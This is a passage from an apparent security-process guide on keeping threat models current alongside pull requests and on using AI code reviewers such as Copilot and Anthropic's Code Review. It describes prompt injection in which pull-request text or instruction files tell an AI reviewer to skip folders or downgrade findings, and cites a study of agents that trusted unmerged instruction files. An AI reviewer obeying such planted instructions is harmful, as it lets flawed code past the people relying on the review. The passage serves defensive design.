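Whoever submits a pull request controls its description, code comments, documentation and tests, as well as the code. Chen and colleagues treat all of this as untrusted, because the submitter's account may have been stolen or a coding agent may have written the change. The pull request might include a comment saying that another component already checks permissions, and a new test based on the same mistaken assumption. The reviewer has to confirm such claims in code that the pull request doesn't change.

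AI reviewers add another risk because they may follow instructions in the text they are reviewing. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents from four providers in live build pipelines and found that all were vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The worst of these worked because agents trusted instruction files from unmerged contributions.

GitHub and Anthropic have made opposite choices about where their code reviewers get instructions. In July, GitHub (2026) changed its Copilot reviewer to read them from the pull request's own branch, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), Anthropic's Code Review reads its main instruction file, REVIEW.md, only from the pull request's target branch or the repository's default branch. It accepts instructions to skip folders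 or lower the severity of a finding only if the default branch is protected.

GitHub's choice is convenient for improving instructions but unsuitable for a security check, since an author could tell the reviewer to ignore the folder that the pull request changes. Copilot's reviews now run behind a firewall by default, which limits what a misled reviewer could send out. However, GitHub notes that the firewall doesn't yet work on machines that customers run themselves, and a firewall can't correct a biased review. If the company uses Copilot, it should disregard the AI review of any pull request that edits the instructions and have a person review that pull request.

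For the same reason, the check should take its rules and the list of existing threats from the main branch, and treat the pull request's version of the threat model as a proposal. If it read only the proposed version, deleting the threat about hidden tests would also delete the requirement to pass that threat's test.

### What AI reviewers can add

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation says that the service posts findings by severity but never approves or blocks a merge. A company can write its own check that reads the number of serious findings and blocks the merge if there are any. The check should also block the merge if that number is missing, because a review that fails or times out ends with the same neutral result as a completed one and posts no findings. In a separate Anthropic guide, a code owner still approves each change.

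The average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, according to Anthropic. Forty pull requests a month would therefore cost roughly $600 to $1,000.

Tools such as ThreMoLIA draft threat models. Updating an existing threat model is a different task, because the tool must detect when a code change has made a statement in it false.

Anthropic says that Code Review flags statements in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions, when a pull request makes them outdated. A few of the threat model's assumptions could go in that file, such as "programs in the sandbox can't open any connection". A link from REVIEW.md to the full threat model wouldn't work, because Code Review doesn't open files that REVIEW.md mentions.

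This description comes from the tool's maker, and neither independent study tested it. Isbarov's group studied attacks on AI agents, and Chen's group measured how well reviewers find flaws in code. The company could test the tool on 20 old pull requests, including five known to have made the threat model outdated, and count how many of the five it flags and how many false alarms it raises.

Instructions to an AI reviewer don't guarantee compliance either. GitHub warns that Copilot may not follow every instruction and may overlook some if the instruction file is very long. The company should use the reviewer as an extra check and enforce firm rules, such as the ban on connections, with ordinary tests.

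An engineer's coding agent could also draft the threat-model update along with the code. This saves time, but if the agent misunderstands the sandbox, it may make the same mistake in both. The owner should compare the draft with the diagram and the test results before approving it.

### Stale documents and box-ticking

People often object to keeping a threat model because it soon stops matching the system. Suppose five of the 40 pull requests a team merges each month change something the threat model describes. After six months, a reviewer has 30 changes to reconstruct, and some of the people who made them may have left. The threat model can then be worse than none if someone relies on its outdated claim that the sandbox is offline.

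Another objection is that regular reviews turn into box-ticking. If every pull request includes the template, the right answer to its first three questions will be "no" for 35 out of 40 pull requests, and engineers will soon type "no" without reading the questions.

Supporters of small updates reply that tying each one to a code change reduces both problems. The engineer who adds a data flow writes two lines about it while she still remembers why she added it, and reviewers have something specific to check. The company can also show the template only when a pull request changes files in certain folders, such as those for the sandbox, graders or import code.

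This reply is plausible, but the studies of pull requests don't test it. Siddiq's group found that people closed small changes quickly, which could mean that the changes were easy to review or that nobody looked closely. A template limited to certain folders also won't appear when an engineer puts a risky change somewhere unexpected.

The company can test its reviews much as it tests its annotators. Every few months, the security lead could take ten merged pull requests whose authors answered "no" and check whether that answer was correct. She could also submit a harmless pull request that breaks a rule, such as one that adds an outside logging service without updating the diagram, and see whether a reviewer objects. If nobody does, she withdraws it and asks the reviewers what they looked at.

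Small updates can also hide a gradual change. Five pull requests might each allow one more address through the training cluster's firewall, each for a good reason, until a training job can send data almost anywhere. The team should therefore reread the whole diagram and list of assumptions before each training run and compare them with the cluster's actual settings.
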